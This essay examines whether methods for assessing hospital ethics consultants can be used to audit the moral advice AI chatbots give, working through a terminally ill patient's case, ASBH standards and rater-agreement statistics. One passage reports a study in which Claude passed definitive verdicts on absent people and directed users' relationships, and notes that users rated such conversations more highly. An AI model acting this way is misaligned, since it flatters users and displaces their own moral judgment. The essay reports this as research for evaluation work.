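# Lessons from clinical ethics consultation for assessing AI ethical guidance

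## What ethics consultants do and where AI now gives moral advice

In clinical ethics consultation, a person or small team helps, on request, when people involved in a patient's care are uncertain or disagree about what is right. A nurse may think that a treatment has become cruel, or two daughters may want opposite things for their unconscious father. Someone calls the hospital's ethics service, and a consultant comes to talk it through. The service spread quickly in the United States. *Domains of quality for clinical ethics case consultation* (Leslie, Cherry and colleagues, 2016) reports that about 1% of US hospitals had an ethics committee in 1983 and over 90% by 1998, partly because the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, began requiring some way to handle such dilemmas in 1992.

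Clinical ethics consultants are involved in life-and-death decisions, so their field has spent decades trying to find out who does the work well. People now take moral questions to AI chatbots, and someone should check that advice too. AI moral advice here means what an AI system says when someone asks what they, or another person, ought to do. An audit is a systematic check of an adviser against stated criteria by someone other than the adviser. Whether hospitals' methods for assessing consultants could be used to audit AI moral advice depends a good deal on what consultants do.

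### Who asks, who answers, and about what

The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH) publishes the main US standards for ethics consultation, *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultation*, now in its third edition. The description below is based on a draft of that edition that ASBH sent out for comment, titled *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultants*. The final wording may differ.

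Anyone with a stake in the patient's care may ask for a consultation: the patient, relatives, clinicians, administrators, or a surrogate, who decides for a patient who cannot. Consultants are often nurses, physicians, social workers or chaplains who have taken on a second role, and they work alone or in small teams. ASBH no longer supports consultation by a hospital's whole ethics committee, though it still sees a role for the committee in adjudicating certain disputes.

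ASBH lists 24 typical concerns, each of which appeared in at least four representative publications. Many are about end-of-life care, including whether to limit life-prolonging treatment, whether to attempt resuscitation, and what to do when a family demands treatment that the doctors think is futile. Others involve scarce resources, religious belief, conscientious objection by staff, or who is entitled to decide for a patient. Requests for legal advice and allegations of misconduct should go to other parts of the hospital.

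The consultant advises but does not decide. A well-informed patient with decision-making capacity, roughly the ability to understand and weigh a choice about her own care, may refuse any treatment, whatever her family or doctors think. If she lacks capacity, a surrogate generally decides. Clinicians decide which treatments are medically indicated, and the courts are a last resort. Not every clinician believes that consultants only advise. In *Ethicists can counter clinicians perceptions of consults as unhelpful*, the ethicist Heesters describes colleagues who fear that ethicists will undermine their authority, while Jordan Potter, director of ethics at an Indianapolis health network, describes others who expect ethicists to simply approve the team's plan.

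### The facilitation model

ASBH's standard approach is the facilitation model. The consultant clarifies the question, brings out the parties' values and identifies the acceptable options, and does not impose a personal choice among them. In ASBH's draft the work has ten steps, which in practice must overlap a good deal:

1. Identify and analyze the ethical question or conflict.
2. Gather background from the medical record, hospital policy, professional codes and the literature.
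3. Talk with the people involved, to establish the facts and learn their values, goals and preferences.
4. Explain the ethical concepts and norms that bear on the case.
5. Identify the ethically acceptable options and give a reason for each.
6. Help the parties understand one another.
7. Support a decision while respecting their different cultures, religions and moral commitments.
8. Bring the medical facts and the values together in an ethical analysis.
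9. Make recommendations, where appropriate.
10. Use mediation or another way of resolving conflict, where appropriate.

In the ninth step, consultants make definite recommendations as part of facilitation. Most often these concern procedure, such as trying again to reach the patient's daughter, assessing the patient's capacity, or holding another family meeting in a week. Consultants also advise against unethical courses, and when only one of the proposed courses is justifiable, they explain why the others are not. When several are acceptable, ASBH asks for caution. The best decision is then the one that fits the patient's values and the clinicians' medical judgment, within the limits of law and hospital policy, and the consultant's own leanings should not decide it.

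Ethics consultants are hard to assess because many cases have no single correct recommendation to compare theirs against, and philosophers dispute whether anyone has the kind of moral expertise that would supply one.

### A running case

One of ASBH's examples illustrates the model. A terminally ill patient with decision-making capacity says clearly that she wants her life-sustaining treatment stopped. Her family is not willing to "give up" and presses her to continue. She agrees to wait for a time, although she does not want to. Suppose her nurse, uneasy about the delay, asks for a consultation.

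The consultant would begin by defining the question, which is whether the patient's agreement to wait is her own decision, perhaps made to give people she loves more time, or whether she has simply given in. That is a harder question than whether treatment should stop, which she has the authority to answer and has, in a sense, answered twice. The consultant would then read the chart, ask the physicians what waiting will be like for her, and confirm that nobody has reason to doubt her capacity. ASBH warns that patients and relatives can find it hard to speak in front of a group, so it would make sense to talk with her alone before any family meeting.

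ASBH counts at least two ethically acceptable options here, presumably to stop now, as she first asked, or to wait, as she has agreed. Continuing after she has firmly refused is not one of them. The consultant may talk to the family about why her values should govern, and may run the meeting so that everyone gets a turn to speak and hears a fair summary of the others' views. The consultant should not steer her toward stopping, even if privately convinced that stopping is better. ASBH concedes that there is a fine line between educating someone and unduly influencing them.

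A sensible recommendation would therefore be mostly about procedure. The family and the team agree on a date to revisit the decision, and everyone accepts that the decision is the patient's and that she can change her mind before then. The consultant enters a consultation record in her chart, stating the ethics question, the facts, the analysis and the recommendation.

Now suppose her son, at home that night, asks a chatbot how to persuade his mother to keep going. He supplies all the facts, and nobody else in the family is there to correct them. Most AI moral advice is given this way, and it resembles what hospitals call a "curbside" consultation, in which a colleague wants a quick informal opinion on a live case. ASBH generally advises consultants to decline such requests, or to answer only in general terms, because the requester's account may be incomplete and may leave out other people's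 views.

### What an assessor can examine

Leslie and colleagues' paper is the plan for a review of how people measure the quality of ethics consultation. They found around 28,000 articles that touch on the subject and guessed that about 4,000 discuss quality specifically. To sort the possible measures, they used the Donabedian framework, which is common in health care research and divides measures into structure, process and outcome. Structure covers what a service has in place, such as staff support, someone on call and trained consultants. The adviser's competence is the part of structure that matters most when judging an adviser rather than a department.

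Competence is the knowledge and skills that let an adviser do the work well across cases. In the running case, it includes knowing the law on refusal of treatment and being able to help a tired woman talk about her own wishes when she says she will do whatever her children want. One good consultation does not establish competence, since the case may have been easy or the consultant lucky.

An assessor can also examine how the advice came about, including whether the consultant spoke to the patient directly, whether the family was heard, and whether there is a record in the chart. Rules about these things are called process standards, and an assessor can check whether they were met without knowing what the right answer was.

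An outcome is a change that the advice brings about in decisions, care or people. Leslie and colleagues give examples including patient satisfaction, the resolution of conflict, the use of hospital resources and the moral distress of staff (the strain of being unable to do what one thinks right). ASBH argues for process standards on the grounds that the final result alone does not show how good a consultation was. For example, a patient might stop treatment the next morning, or she might choose to wait and still be on treatment when she dies three weeks later. Either result could follow an excellent consultation or a bad one.

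Whatever the assessor measures, the measurement may be unreliable or invalid. Reliability is how closely the results agree when someone repeats the measurement or another rater makes it. Validity is how well the measurement captures what it is supposed to capture.

Suppose two raters each mark 100 consultation records as pass or fail, using a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Both pass 85 of the records and both fail 5, and they split on the remaining 10. They agree 90% of the time, which sounds excellent. But each rater passes 90 records out of 100, so two people handing out passes at random at that rate would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Kappa is a measure of agreement that subtracts what chance would produce:

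kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters are much less reliable than one would think from their 90% raw agreement.

Raters can also agree perfectly and still be wrong, so high reliability does not guarantee validity. If two raters give full marks to any record that recommends honoring the patient's wishes, neither will notice when the consultant never asked the patient whether her wishes had changed. Low reliability does limit validity, because a score that depends on who gave it cannot closely reflect the quality of the advice.

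### Who asks AI systems for moral advice

Good figures on moral advice from AI are scarce, mostly because surveys tend to ask about related subjects instead. The largest count is in Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which analyzed a million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from March and April 2026. In roughly 6% of them, people wanted to know what they should do in their own lives. Anthropic sorted these conversations into nine topics, one of which was ethics. The four largest topics, health, careers, relationships and money, made up 76% together, and the smallest of them had 11%, so ethics must have had less than 11%. This surely understates the share of moral questions, because Anthropic filed each conversation under its most prominent topic. The son's question about his mother, for example, would probably have gone under health or relationships.

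Other studies used self-reports. Among the 121 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% said they ask a chatbot for advice on personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, and 12% said they never do. The rate in the general public is probably lower, since 43% of these participants used a chatbot several times a day. In *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) asked 695 US adults how often they seek moral advice from an AI chatbot. People who prayed and attended services more often also sought this advice more often (the correlations were 0.31 and 0.33 in two samples), apparently mainly because they sought moral advice more often from everyone. This suggests that people consult chatbots in addition to friends and relatives rather than in place of them, though correlations of this kind can't settle the question. In Anthropic's sample,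 22% of people mentioned having also turned to another source of support, and some told Claude they were using AI because they could not reach or afford a professional.

General surveys give such different figures that their wording and samples must explain much of the gap. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that one in ten use chatbots for emotional support. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of US internet users have significant emotional or social interactions with language models, and described these users as seeking advice on important life issues, among other things. *How the World Lives with AI*, from the research organization Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), covers more than 6,000 people in 70 countries during 2025 and reports that 67% used AI for emotional support at least monthly. Its respondents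 also trusted chatbots more than faith leaders, though less than family doctors. None of these surveys measured how often people use AI for moral advice. The most direct description of that use is anecdotal. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some people in online discussions said they used AI to think through ethical dilemmas, while others doubted that it should have any part in shaping moral beliefs.

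The evidence on patients' use of AI is about health advice. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration* cites a 2026 poll by the health research group KFF in which roughly a third of US adults said they turn to chatbots for health advice. Some of that advice must be moral, since whether to stop a treatment is both a health question and a moral one, but the poll doesn't measure how much.

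The evidence on clinicians is weaker still. A March 2026 survey of 1,165 physicians in seven countries, reported in EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians' AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes*, found that 92% use generative AI in their practice, but that figure covers every kind of use. On ethics in particular, there are mainly concerns. The bioethicist Craig Klugman told Kusterbeck (2024), in *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions*, that clinicians might use AI to bypass the ethics service, because an algorithm is easier to ignore than a colleague who has written in the chart. In contrast, one trainee in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of German general practice, called AI a tool without morals or ethics and said that those stay with the doctors.

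*Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* describes proposals for programs that would do the clinical ethicist's consulting work, and notes their appeal to hospitals that would otherwise have to recruit and pay specialists. In *Putting AI to the Test*, from the University of Miami Miller School of Medicine, researchers gave five chatbots three clinical scenarios, including one about withdrawing care and one in which the chatbot served as a patient's surrogate. They judged the chatbots valuable but unable to make ethical decisions independently. Independent decision-making may be the wrong standard for a consulting role, since ethics consultants don't make the decisions either.

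AI moral advice does seem to influence people. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) found that participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models but were equally persuaded by both on everyday moral dilemmas. In another of the paper's experiments, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with no reasons, and only patently absurd reasons seemed to reduce the model's influence. An ethics consultant whose patients responded to advice this way would have reason to worry about undue influence.

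Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of the same problem in 1.5 million Claude conversations. They searched for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example because the user handed a moral judgment over to the AI. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand was a severe case. In one pattern they found, Claude gave definitive verdicts on absent people, calling them "toxic" or "narcissistic", and told the user what to do about the relationship.

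### Three questions about transfer

Hospitals built their assessment methods around human advisers. One can ask three questions about each method to find out whether it could help audit AI moral advice.

A method for assessing ethics consultants may depend on something that is true of people but not of AI systems. An exam, for example, assumes that someone who can answer questions about surrogates on paper will use that knowledge at the bedside and will still have it next year. Neither assumption is safe for an AI system, because the exam questions may have been in the model's training data and the company may replace the model next month under the same product name. A method with this problem may need repair before it is useful, however little it costs to run.

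An auditor can put the running case to a chatbot a thousand times, changing only the patient's age, her religion, or whether the son or the nurse is asking, and count how often the advice changes. A human consultant would remember the earlier versions. The expensive part is rating the answers, and developers already use AI for some of that work. Anthropic used one of its own models to grade the guidance conversations for sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with the user, and checked a small subset by hand. Someone has to establish the reliability and validity of an automatic grader, just as for any other rater.

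Some known faults in rating ethics advice lie with the rater and will be there whoever gave the advice. If raters are too easily impressed by a well-written record, they will be at least as impressed by a chatbot's. Other faults may get worse. An old difficulty with satisfaction surveys is that a family may be happiest with the consultant who took its side, and the son in the running case might well give his best rating to a chatbot that helped him wear his mother down. Sharma and colleagues found something similar in Claude's user feedback, where conversations they flagged as moderately or severely disempowering got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline.

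## What standard moral advice can be measured against

Anyone who discounts a high rating from the son in the running case must think good advice is more than advice the asker likes. Every way of measuring advice depends on some view of what makes advice good, and researchers often don't state theirs. *Evaluation of clinical ethics support services and its normativity* (Schildmann, Molewijk and colleagues, 2013) points out that few studies of ethics services are explicit about the moral premises behind their goals and design.

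A researcher who counts the days patients spend in intensive care and reports a drop as a success assumes that a shorter stay is better. It probably was better for a patient who wanted to stop treatment, but the service failed a patient who wanted every possible day. Schildmann and colleagues look for such premises in both descriptive and outcome studies. They also describe a third approach, in which researchers reconstruct the norms of quality for a service and are open about their own premises. This approach can help an assessor only if people in the field accept some norms of quality.

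### Experts disagree about the goals

McClimans and colleagues interviewed 19 experts about what US clinical ethics services are for and identified twelve objectives and nine outcomes. Rasoal, Skovdahl and colleagues (2017) reproduce both lists in *Clinical Ethics Support for Healthcare Personnel*. The objectives were mediation, counselling, hospitality, empowerment, managing moral distress, morally better decisions and actions, education, critical thinking, awareness of ethics, being of service, preventive ethics and better patient care. The outcomes were satisfaction with the service's process or expertise, satisfaction with its recommendations, an end to non-beneficial treatment, fewer lawsuits, consensus, productivity, integration, transformation of individuals and transformation of institutions.

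The experts differed over which objectives matter most, and some of the outcomes conflict. If a family threatens to sue unless doctors keep treating a dying man, the hospital may be able to avoid either the lawsuit or the non-beneficial treatment, but not both. An ethics consultation service judged on how well it prevents lawsuits would score well for advising the hospital to continue the treatment.

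McClimans, Pressgrove and Campbell (2019), in *Objectives and outcomes of clinical ethics services*, tried to narrow the lists with a Delphi study, in which a panel answers questions over several rounds to try to reach agreement. They recruited participants through two professional mailing lists and by writing to 19 experts. At least 70% of participants agreed on seven objectives: mediation, counselling, education, policy work, morally better decisions and actions, help with moral distress, and the creation of a "moral space". They agreed less about outcomes, the results that would show whether consultants had met their objectives. No outcome reached 70%, and five reached 51%: ethical justification, transformation of the institution, better quality of life, principled consensus, and satisfaction with the service's expertise.

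Even the 51% figure may overstate agreement on the outcomes. Participants picked a top five from ten outcomes and a top ten from 17 objectives. If agreement means the share of participants who put an item on their list, people choosing at random would include each outcome 50% of the time and each objective 59% of the time. The threshold for "moderate" agreement would therefore be close to what random choice would produce. Agreement on the seven objectives above 70% is more clearly above chance.

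Published evaluations are just as varied in what they measure. Bell, Salis and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical ethics consultations*, reviewed 48 studies and found that they mostly lacked validated tools. Thirty-one reported on quality (satisfaction, for example), 23 on process and 19 on clinical factors. Bell and colleagues also note that critical care societies have recommended consultation as a way to prevent inappropriate treatment, a goal that patients and families may not share. Services also disagree on whether to give advice. Rasoal and colleagues summarize a national survey of US hospitals in which 65% of services always made recommendations and 6% never did, so a rater who expects a recommendation would always fail that 6%.

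Bell and colleagues argue that one outcome can be more defensible than another because it fits the patient's enduring values, or because it avoids harms, such as pain, that patients and clinicians both want to avoid. This seems right for clear cases. It helps less in the running case, where the patient wants to stop treatment and may also want to give her children more time, since both wishes could be enduring.

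ASBH admits that the field has not yet established outcomes that are both meaningful and measurable. For now it suggests four widely used ones: ethicality, the experience of the people involved, conflict resolution, and what the staff learned. It prefers that services ask about experience rather than satisfaction, because someone can dislike the result of a sound process and still feel heard. Ethicality is the degree to which practice conforms to established ethical standards, and it was already in the second edition of 2011. Only ethicality directly concerns whether the decision was acceptable. If the mother's family talked her into continuing indefinitely, everyone might feel heard, the conflict would be resolved, and the nurses might learn a lot about the law on refusing treatment. Yet ASBH knows of no widely available tool for measuring ethicality. Many services present their cases to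 the hospital's ethics committee afterward for its opinion, a method ASBH calls subjective.

That definition depends on which standards are established at the time. The second edition's example is that doctors should tell a patient about a medical error that seriously harmed her, a standard ASBH described as relatively new. A consultant who advised silence some decades earlier would presumably have met the standards of the time. Most people would still say the advice was wrong, which suggests that what is right can differ from what established standards require. Bioethicists have argued for decades about which of the two a consultant can be an expert in.

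### Engelhardt's case against moral expertise

The philosopher H. Tristram Engelhardt Jr. held that consultants cannot be experts in what is right, at least in a secular hospital. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. To be an expert in what is right for everyone in the hospital, a consultant would need to know a morality that has authority over all of them.
2. The people there hold many moralities, which conflict on matters as basic as abortion and euthanasia.
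3. Nobody can prove that one of these moralities is correct without relying on premises that the others reject.
4. So what consultants actually know is the ethics that law and public policy have made official in their jurisdiction.

Engelhardt concluded that consultants work much as lawyers do and should tell their clients so. This was not relativism, because he thought that people who share a religious or other moral tradition can give one another real moral guidance (Frush and Curlin, 2026, *Who am I to Say?*). A Catholic patient, for example, would do best with a Catholic physician and a Catholic consultant.

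The argument requires too much in one respect. People whose moralities have different foundations can still agree about cases. A Catholic and a utilitarian may both think that the patient should hear about the surgeon's error. Expertise also doesn't usually require a proof that would convince every possible opponent. But even if Engelhardt is wrong about this, and some people are better than others at working out what is right, there is no agreed way to identify them, so an assessor can't use their verdicts as an answer key.

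Engelhardt also doubted that ASBH could speak for the field. Only about sixty of its roughly 1,600 members (under 4%) commented on the second edition, and sixty is about 0.2% of the roughly 29,000 people who then did ethics consultations in the US. But according to *Conceptualizing and Fostering the Quality of CES Through a Dutch National Network*, 21 scholars wrote the first edition over six three-day meetings and took comments on a draft, and ASBH opened a draft of the second to comment in 2009. It is hard to know why most members didn't comment. Some may have found the draft uncontroversial, while Engelhardt reported that others stayed silent to avoid giving it legitimacy.

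I would not put much weight on the count either way, but its relevance depends on the claim at issue.

The low response is more a reason to doubt that the document reflects a consensus than to doubt that it is true. Approval by all 1,600 members would not have made it true, and Engelhardt would agree. Even so, the norms consultants rely on most, such as a capable patient's right to refuse treatment, get their authority from courts, legislatures and professional codes, and would have it even if ASBH had never published anything.

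### The defense from settled norms

Mark Aulisio and Robert Arnold, two of the main writers of ASBH's standards, accept much of Engelhardt's view and think consultation doesn't need moral truth. They say the usual question is who should be allowed to decide. Aulisio gives the example of a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a lifesaving blood transfusion. The consultant doesn't need to work out whether the patient's beliefs are true, because the patient has a right to be wrong.

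On this view, consultants know the settled norms of law, policy and professional ethics, and how they apply to a case. A consultant can rule out a proposed course of action that breaks one of those norms without ranking the others. This means consultants can give real guidance even if they don't claim to know which decision is best. Lisa Rasmussen defends a similar position. As Rasoal and colleagues summarize it, consultants have an expertise that takes training, but their conclusions aren't binding.

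Shea (2024), in *The Ethics of Clinical Ethics*, argues that consultants cannot avoid taking sides among moralities by identifying only the permissible options, because any way of deciding what is permissible takes a side. The norm that a capable patient may refuse any treatment, for instance, gives autonomy more weight than some traditions do. Shea mainly criticizes the bioethicist Evan DeRenzo, who called the idea of a "most ethically justifiable solution" an insult to citizens of a pluralistic society, yet thought consultants could identify a range of permissible choices. Shea replies that if moral disagreement rules out naming the best choice, it also rules out naming the permissible ones.

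Shea is right that the range is not neutral, but it is usually easier to defend than a ranking. A consultant who concluded that the mother should stop treatment today would have to weigh her suffering against her children's grief and whatever she still hopes to do, and reasonable people would weigh these differently. Concluding that nobody may treat her against a firm refusal requires only one norm, which ASBH can support with law, community values and the bioethics literature. Some people reject that norm, but far fewer than would dispute any particular ranking.

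The defense is much weaker where people disagree about the norm itself. In another of Shea's examples, a patient is permanently unconscious and the hospital's policy classifies life support for such patients as inappropriate. The doctor wants to withdraw it, but the family believes life is good in itself, even without consciousness. Following the policy would settle the conflict, but the hospital wrote it, and the hospital's doctor is one of the parties. An assessor who gave full marks for following it would be taking the doctor's side without considering the family's argument.

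### Whether this leaves out moral judgment

Other critics think the trouble with settled norms is that consultants hide behind them. Frush and Curlin want consultants to give directive counsel, meaning that they should say which decisions they think are reasonable and which are not. Their argument draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre:

1. To tell good work from bad in any practice, one has to know what the practice is for.
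2. Ethics consultation can't be for helping people make whatever decision they believe is right for them, because then every freely made decision would count as a good one.
3. Medicine is for the patient's health, which Leon Kass defined as "the well-working of the organism as a whole", and ethics consultation should share that purpose.
4. So consultants should recommend what serves the patient's health, while giving their reasons, presenting counterarguments fairly and respecting the patient's authority to refuse.

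The complaint about free decisions is unfair to ASBH, which rejects pure consensus for much the same reason. If the mother's whole family and all her doctors freely agreed to ignore her refusal, ASBH would still count the decision as unacceptable. Frush and Curlin acknowledge that the claim about health is also disputed, and they list rival goals for medicine, including the relief of suffering, quality of life and the patient's preferences. Health also gives little guidance in the running case, because the patient is dying. Two consultants who both cared about her health could disagree about whether she should wait another two weeks, and an assessor could not mark either of them wrong.

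Still, these critics have identified a real problem. People sometimes call an ethicist to find out what is right and are told what is allowed instead. The philosopher David Adams, whom Shea quotes at length, gives the example of people who disagree about whether sedating a patient to unconsciousness amounts to euthanasia. They are rarely arguing about what the hospital's policy says. If the uneasy nurse in the running case hears only that stopping and waiting are both acceptable, she may be no better off than before she called. Under a fair standard, an adviser would therefore get credit for explaining the reasons for and against each option, whether or not the adviser then chooses one.

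### A range of acceptable options

The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities uses the range of ethically acceptable options as its working standard. The consultant looks for courses of action consistent with the law, professional codes, the bioethics literature and hospital policy, and the people with decision-making authority choose among them. In a Catholic hospital, the consultant should also follow the church's directives for health care, so the range can differ between two hospitals in the same city.

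To turn this into a standard, an assessor would list the courses of action open to the parties, establish who has the authority to decide, and strike out each course that breaks a settled norm, writing down which norm it breaks. For the running case, the result might look like this:

| Course of action | Acceptable? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop treatment now, if she confirms that she wants to | Yes | She has capacity and may refuse treatment |
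| Wait until an agreed date and then ask her again | Yes | She has agreed to wait and can change her mind |
| Continue for as long as the family wishes | No | The decision is hers, and the family cannot make it for her |
| Stop now although she still wants to wait | No | This overrides her too |

Advice can then go wrong by recommending an unacceptable course, omitting an acceptable one, or pushing the patient toward the adviser's favorite. A consultant who told her that waiting was pointless and she should stop today would fail by steering her, even though stopping today is an acceptable course.

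The standard is better for identifying bad advice than for identifying excellent advice. A consultant who spends an hour helping the woman find out what she wants could pass, but so could one who recites the two acceptable options and leaves. The standard also works only if competent raters roughly agree on the range of acceptable advice, which studies of agreement would need to test.

Advice is harder to assess when the son asks his chatbot for help. The table lists treatment decisions, which aren't his to make. His choices are about how to talk to his mother. He may surely tell her that he will miss her and would like more time, and he shouldn't arrange for relatives to call her one after another until she gives in. It is less clear whether he may ask her to hold on until his daughter's wedding. ASBH warns consultants about undue influence, but it doesn't set rules for family members, and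 the law offers little guidance on a conversation like this one. Much of the moral advice people seek from AI is about relationships, work and money, where an assessor will often find fewer settled norms than in a hospital.

### Which law, and whose tradition?

A hospital ethics consultant knows which state the patient is in and can take its laws into account. States have their own rules about, for example, which relative decides for a patient who lacks capacity. A chatbot may not have information about even its user's country. The same answer could be acceptable for one user and bad advice for another.

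For law, at least, an auditor can deal with this fairly directly by giving the chatbot the same case with different locations and checking each answer against the local rules. The auditor can then leave the location out and see whether the chatbot asks for it or states its assumption. Establishing the right range for each place takes the most work, since someone has to know the local law and professional norms.

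Moral traditions are harder to handle. Suppose the son says that in his family the eldest son decides for a sick parent. If the chatbot defers to this, it helps him take over a decision that belongs to his mother, who has capacity. But she may share the tradition and want him to decide, so the chatbot shouldn't dismiss it either. The sensible advice is to ask her. The decision remains hers, and the tradition counts to the extent that she accepts it.

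That solution assumes that the patient has the final say, which is the commitment Shea pointed out. If a user lives somewhere that gives families more authority, the auditor has to decide whether to apply the local norm or the American one. Either choice is a moral judgment, and the auditor should publish it with the results. Shea similarly argues that consultants and hospitals should disclose the moral framework behind their advice.

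The norms that AI companies publish for their models, like the hospital's policy on unconscious patients, come from one of the interested parties. An auditor who graded a model against its maker's norms instead would learn whether the model follows them, but not whether its advice is acceptable to the people who receive it.

### Reasons and authority

In *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, Jeffrey Byrnes and Michael Robinson raise two objections that would remain even if everyone agreed on the range of acceptable options. They mostly have in mind programs that learn from labeled cases. Developers give the program descriptions of cases and proposed treatments, along with clinical ethicists' consensus on whether each treatment is permissible or problematic. The program looks for a pattern in these examples and, in effect, learns the range without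 being given the reasons for it.

The transparency objection is that clinicians need those reasons because they have to justify their decisions to families and colleagues. Byrnes and Robinson base their main example on a real case on which one of them consulted. A 17-year-old who had been HIV-positive since birth began refusing his medication, and his nurses were distressed both by the refusal and by the thought of forcing him. The ethicist agreed that it can be right to force a single lifesaving dose on a distressed patient. But this patient would need medication twice a day indefinitely, and the long-term benefit depended on his cooperation. That distinction gave the nurses a reason they could explain. A program might report only that autonomy outweighed health in this case, which Byrnes and Robinson compare to explaining that a team won because it scored more points.

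Large language models give reasons whenever someone asks, but Byrnes and Robinson argue that these reasons would be rationalizations in a hybrid system where the model explains a separate program's verdict. They imagine an obstetrician who recommends a cesarean because he wants to play golf, then searches online for respectable medical reasons. What he finds might justify some cesareans, but it is not why he recommended this one.

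This is a good objection to the hybrid, but it applies less well to a chatbot that produces both the advice and the reasons. The chatbot's stated reasons may still not be what drove its advice. But for the nurses, the difference between one dose and a lifetime of forced doses is a good reason whoever thought of it, and they can check it against the facts. The true cause of the advice matters more to someone who wants to predict the chatbot's advice about the next patient. An auditor can test whether a stated reason drove the advice by changing the case. If the stated reason is the need for repeated doses, the auditor can make it a single dose and see whether the advice changes or whether the chatbot, much like the obstetrician, gives the same advice with a new reason.

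The authority objection is a dilemma. If clinicians are free to ignore the program, they will follow it only when they already agree, so it adds nothing. If they must obey it, nobody can stop its mistakes. Human consultants' advice isn't binding either, but Byrnes and Robinson answer that a consultant can argue back and learn about the case through conversation, whereas the program has only what the clinician typed in.

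The first half of the dilemma seems wrong. People who are unsure what to do can reasonably give advice some weight without obeying it, as they do with most advice. Landes and colleagues' experiments also suggest that people move toward an AI's moral advice even when it comes without reasons, so the bigger danger may be that optional advice has too much influence. Chatbots can also now argue back and ask questions, which makes them more like human consultants. The objection about information is harder to answer, because a consultant can ask the mother what she wants, while the son's chatbot has only his account. Byrnes and Robinson present their objections as strong reasons against AI consultants, and they doubt, but don't rule out, that someone could overcome them.

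### Whether the standard transfers

The range of acceptable options used in clinical ethics consultation is worth using as a minimum standard for AI moral advice. With it, an auditor can fail an answer that helps a son override his mother, without deciding whether she should stop treatment or wait. For each test case, the auditor should publish the location, the options ruled out and the norm that rules out each one, so that people from other traditions can see where they disagree.

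The standard should transfer best to medical and professional questions, where there is plenty of law and professional guidance. For questions about family, friendship or work, it would be safer to fail only advice that people from very different traditions would reject, and to describe the rest without grading it. Many answers will then pass, and evaluators can't use the standard to tell which of two chatbots gives better advice if both stay within the acceptable range.

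## Whether advisers agree with one another

The simplest way to compare advisers is to give them all the same case and see whether they recommend the same thing. Much of this test's appeal is that nobody needs to know the right answer to run it. If nearly every competent adviser recommends one course, anyone who recommends another should explain why, but if competent advisers disagree widely, an auditor should be slow to fail anyone for an unusual answer.

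### One patient, seven vignettes

In 1993, researchers published a survey of 154 people at an annual meeting of the Society for Bioethics Consultation, with a response rate of 77%. Among the respondents, 81% sat on an ethics committee and 62% were ethics consultants. Respondents said what they would recommend about life-prolonging treatment for a patient in a persistent vegetative state, who is awake at times but shows no sign of awareness. Seven vignettes varied the patient's advance directives (written instructions for future care) and the family's wishes. Fox, Daskal and Stocking (2007) followed up the survey in *Ethics consultants' recommendations for life-prolonging treatment of patients in persistent vegetative state*.

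The consultants generally agreed about one of the seven vignettes, in which the patient's directive and the family both favored stopping treatment. In that case, 93% recommended stopping all life-prolonging treatment. Answers to the other six varied considerably. This is discouraging because a hospital has little need for an ethics consultant when the patient's instructions and the family already agree.

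The patient's wishes carried a lot of weight, but no respondent followed the directive in every vignette. Recommendations were also affected by family wishes, legal constraints, the use of scarce resources, and whether the respondent would personally want life-prolonging treatment in the patient's state. The last of these is the hardest to defend, since under the facilitation model, consultants are supposed to keep their own leanings out of the decision.

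The researchers also looked for guidelines to judge the answers by, but these were generally too equivocal to be useful, so they couldn't tell how much of the variation was error. Some vignettes may have had several acceptable options, in which case two consultants could disagree without either being wrong. The researchers concluded that the field needed clearer standards.

Advisers who share an approach may still make different recommendations. In *Clinical Ethics Consultation*, two American and two Japanese experts analyzed the same case of a patient with Alzheimer's disease. Both pairs tried to build consensus through facilitation, but they differed in their recommendations and in how they assessed the surrogate and the treatments. Four experts are too few to distinguish national differences from personal ones. In *On what grounds?*, Turner, Brummett and Salter found that US consultants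 and educators relied on very different references even for the same topics. They left open whether this leads to different advice.

### Five models, sixty dilemmas

In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on AI. They wrote 60 short dilemmas about clinical practice, medical technology, research and public health, each ending in a yes-or-no question about a proposed action. They put each dilemma three times to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3-8B, a small open model. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero.

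Each model gave the same answer all three times on most dilemmas, from 85% of them for DeepSeek-R1 to 100% for Claude and Llama. Claude refused to answer one dilemma, which left 59 for comparing the models with one another, using each model's majority answer.

Five models make ten pairs, so 59 dilemmas give 590 comparisons. When all five models agree on a dilemma, all ten pairs agree. When one model dissents, six pairs agree, and when the models split 3–2, four do.

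| How the models split | Dilemmas | Agreeing pairs per dilemma | Agreeing pairs in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5–0 | 32 | 10 | 320 |
| 4–1 | 19 | 6 | 114 |
| 3–2 | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| All | 59 | | 466 of 590 (79.0%) |

Some of this agreement would have happened by chance, which is why Mitsuyama and colleagues also report kappa. About 36.5% of the models' majority answers were "yes". Two models answering at random at that rate would both say yes 0.365 × 0.365 = 13.3% of the time and both say no 0.635 × 0.635 = 40.3% of the time. They would therefore agree on 53.6% of dilemmas, and

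kappa = (0.790 − 0.536) / (1 − 0.536) ≈ 0.55

In other words, the models achieved a bit more than half of the agreement that chance left available.

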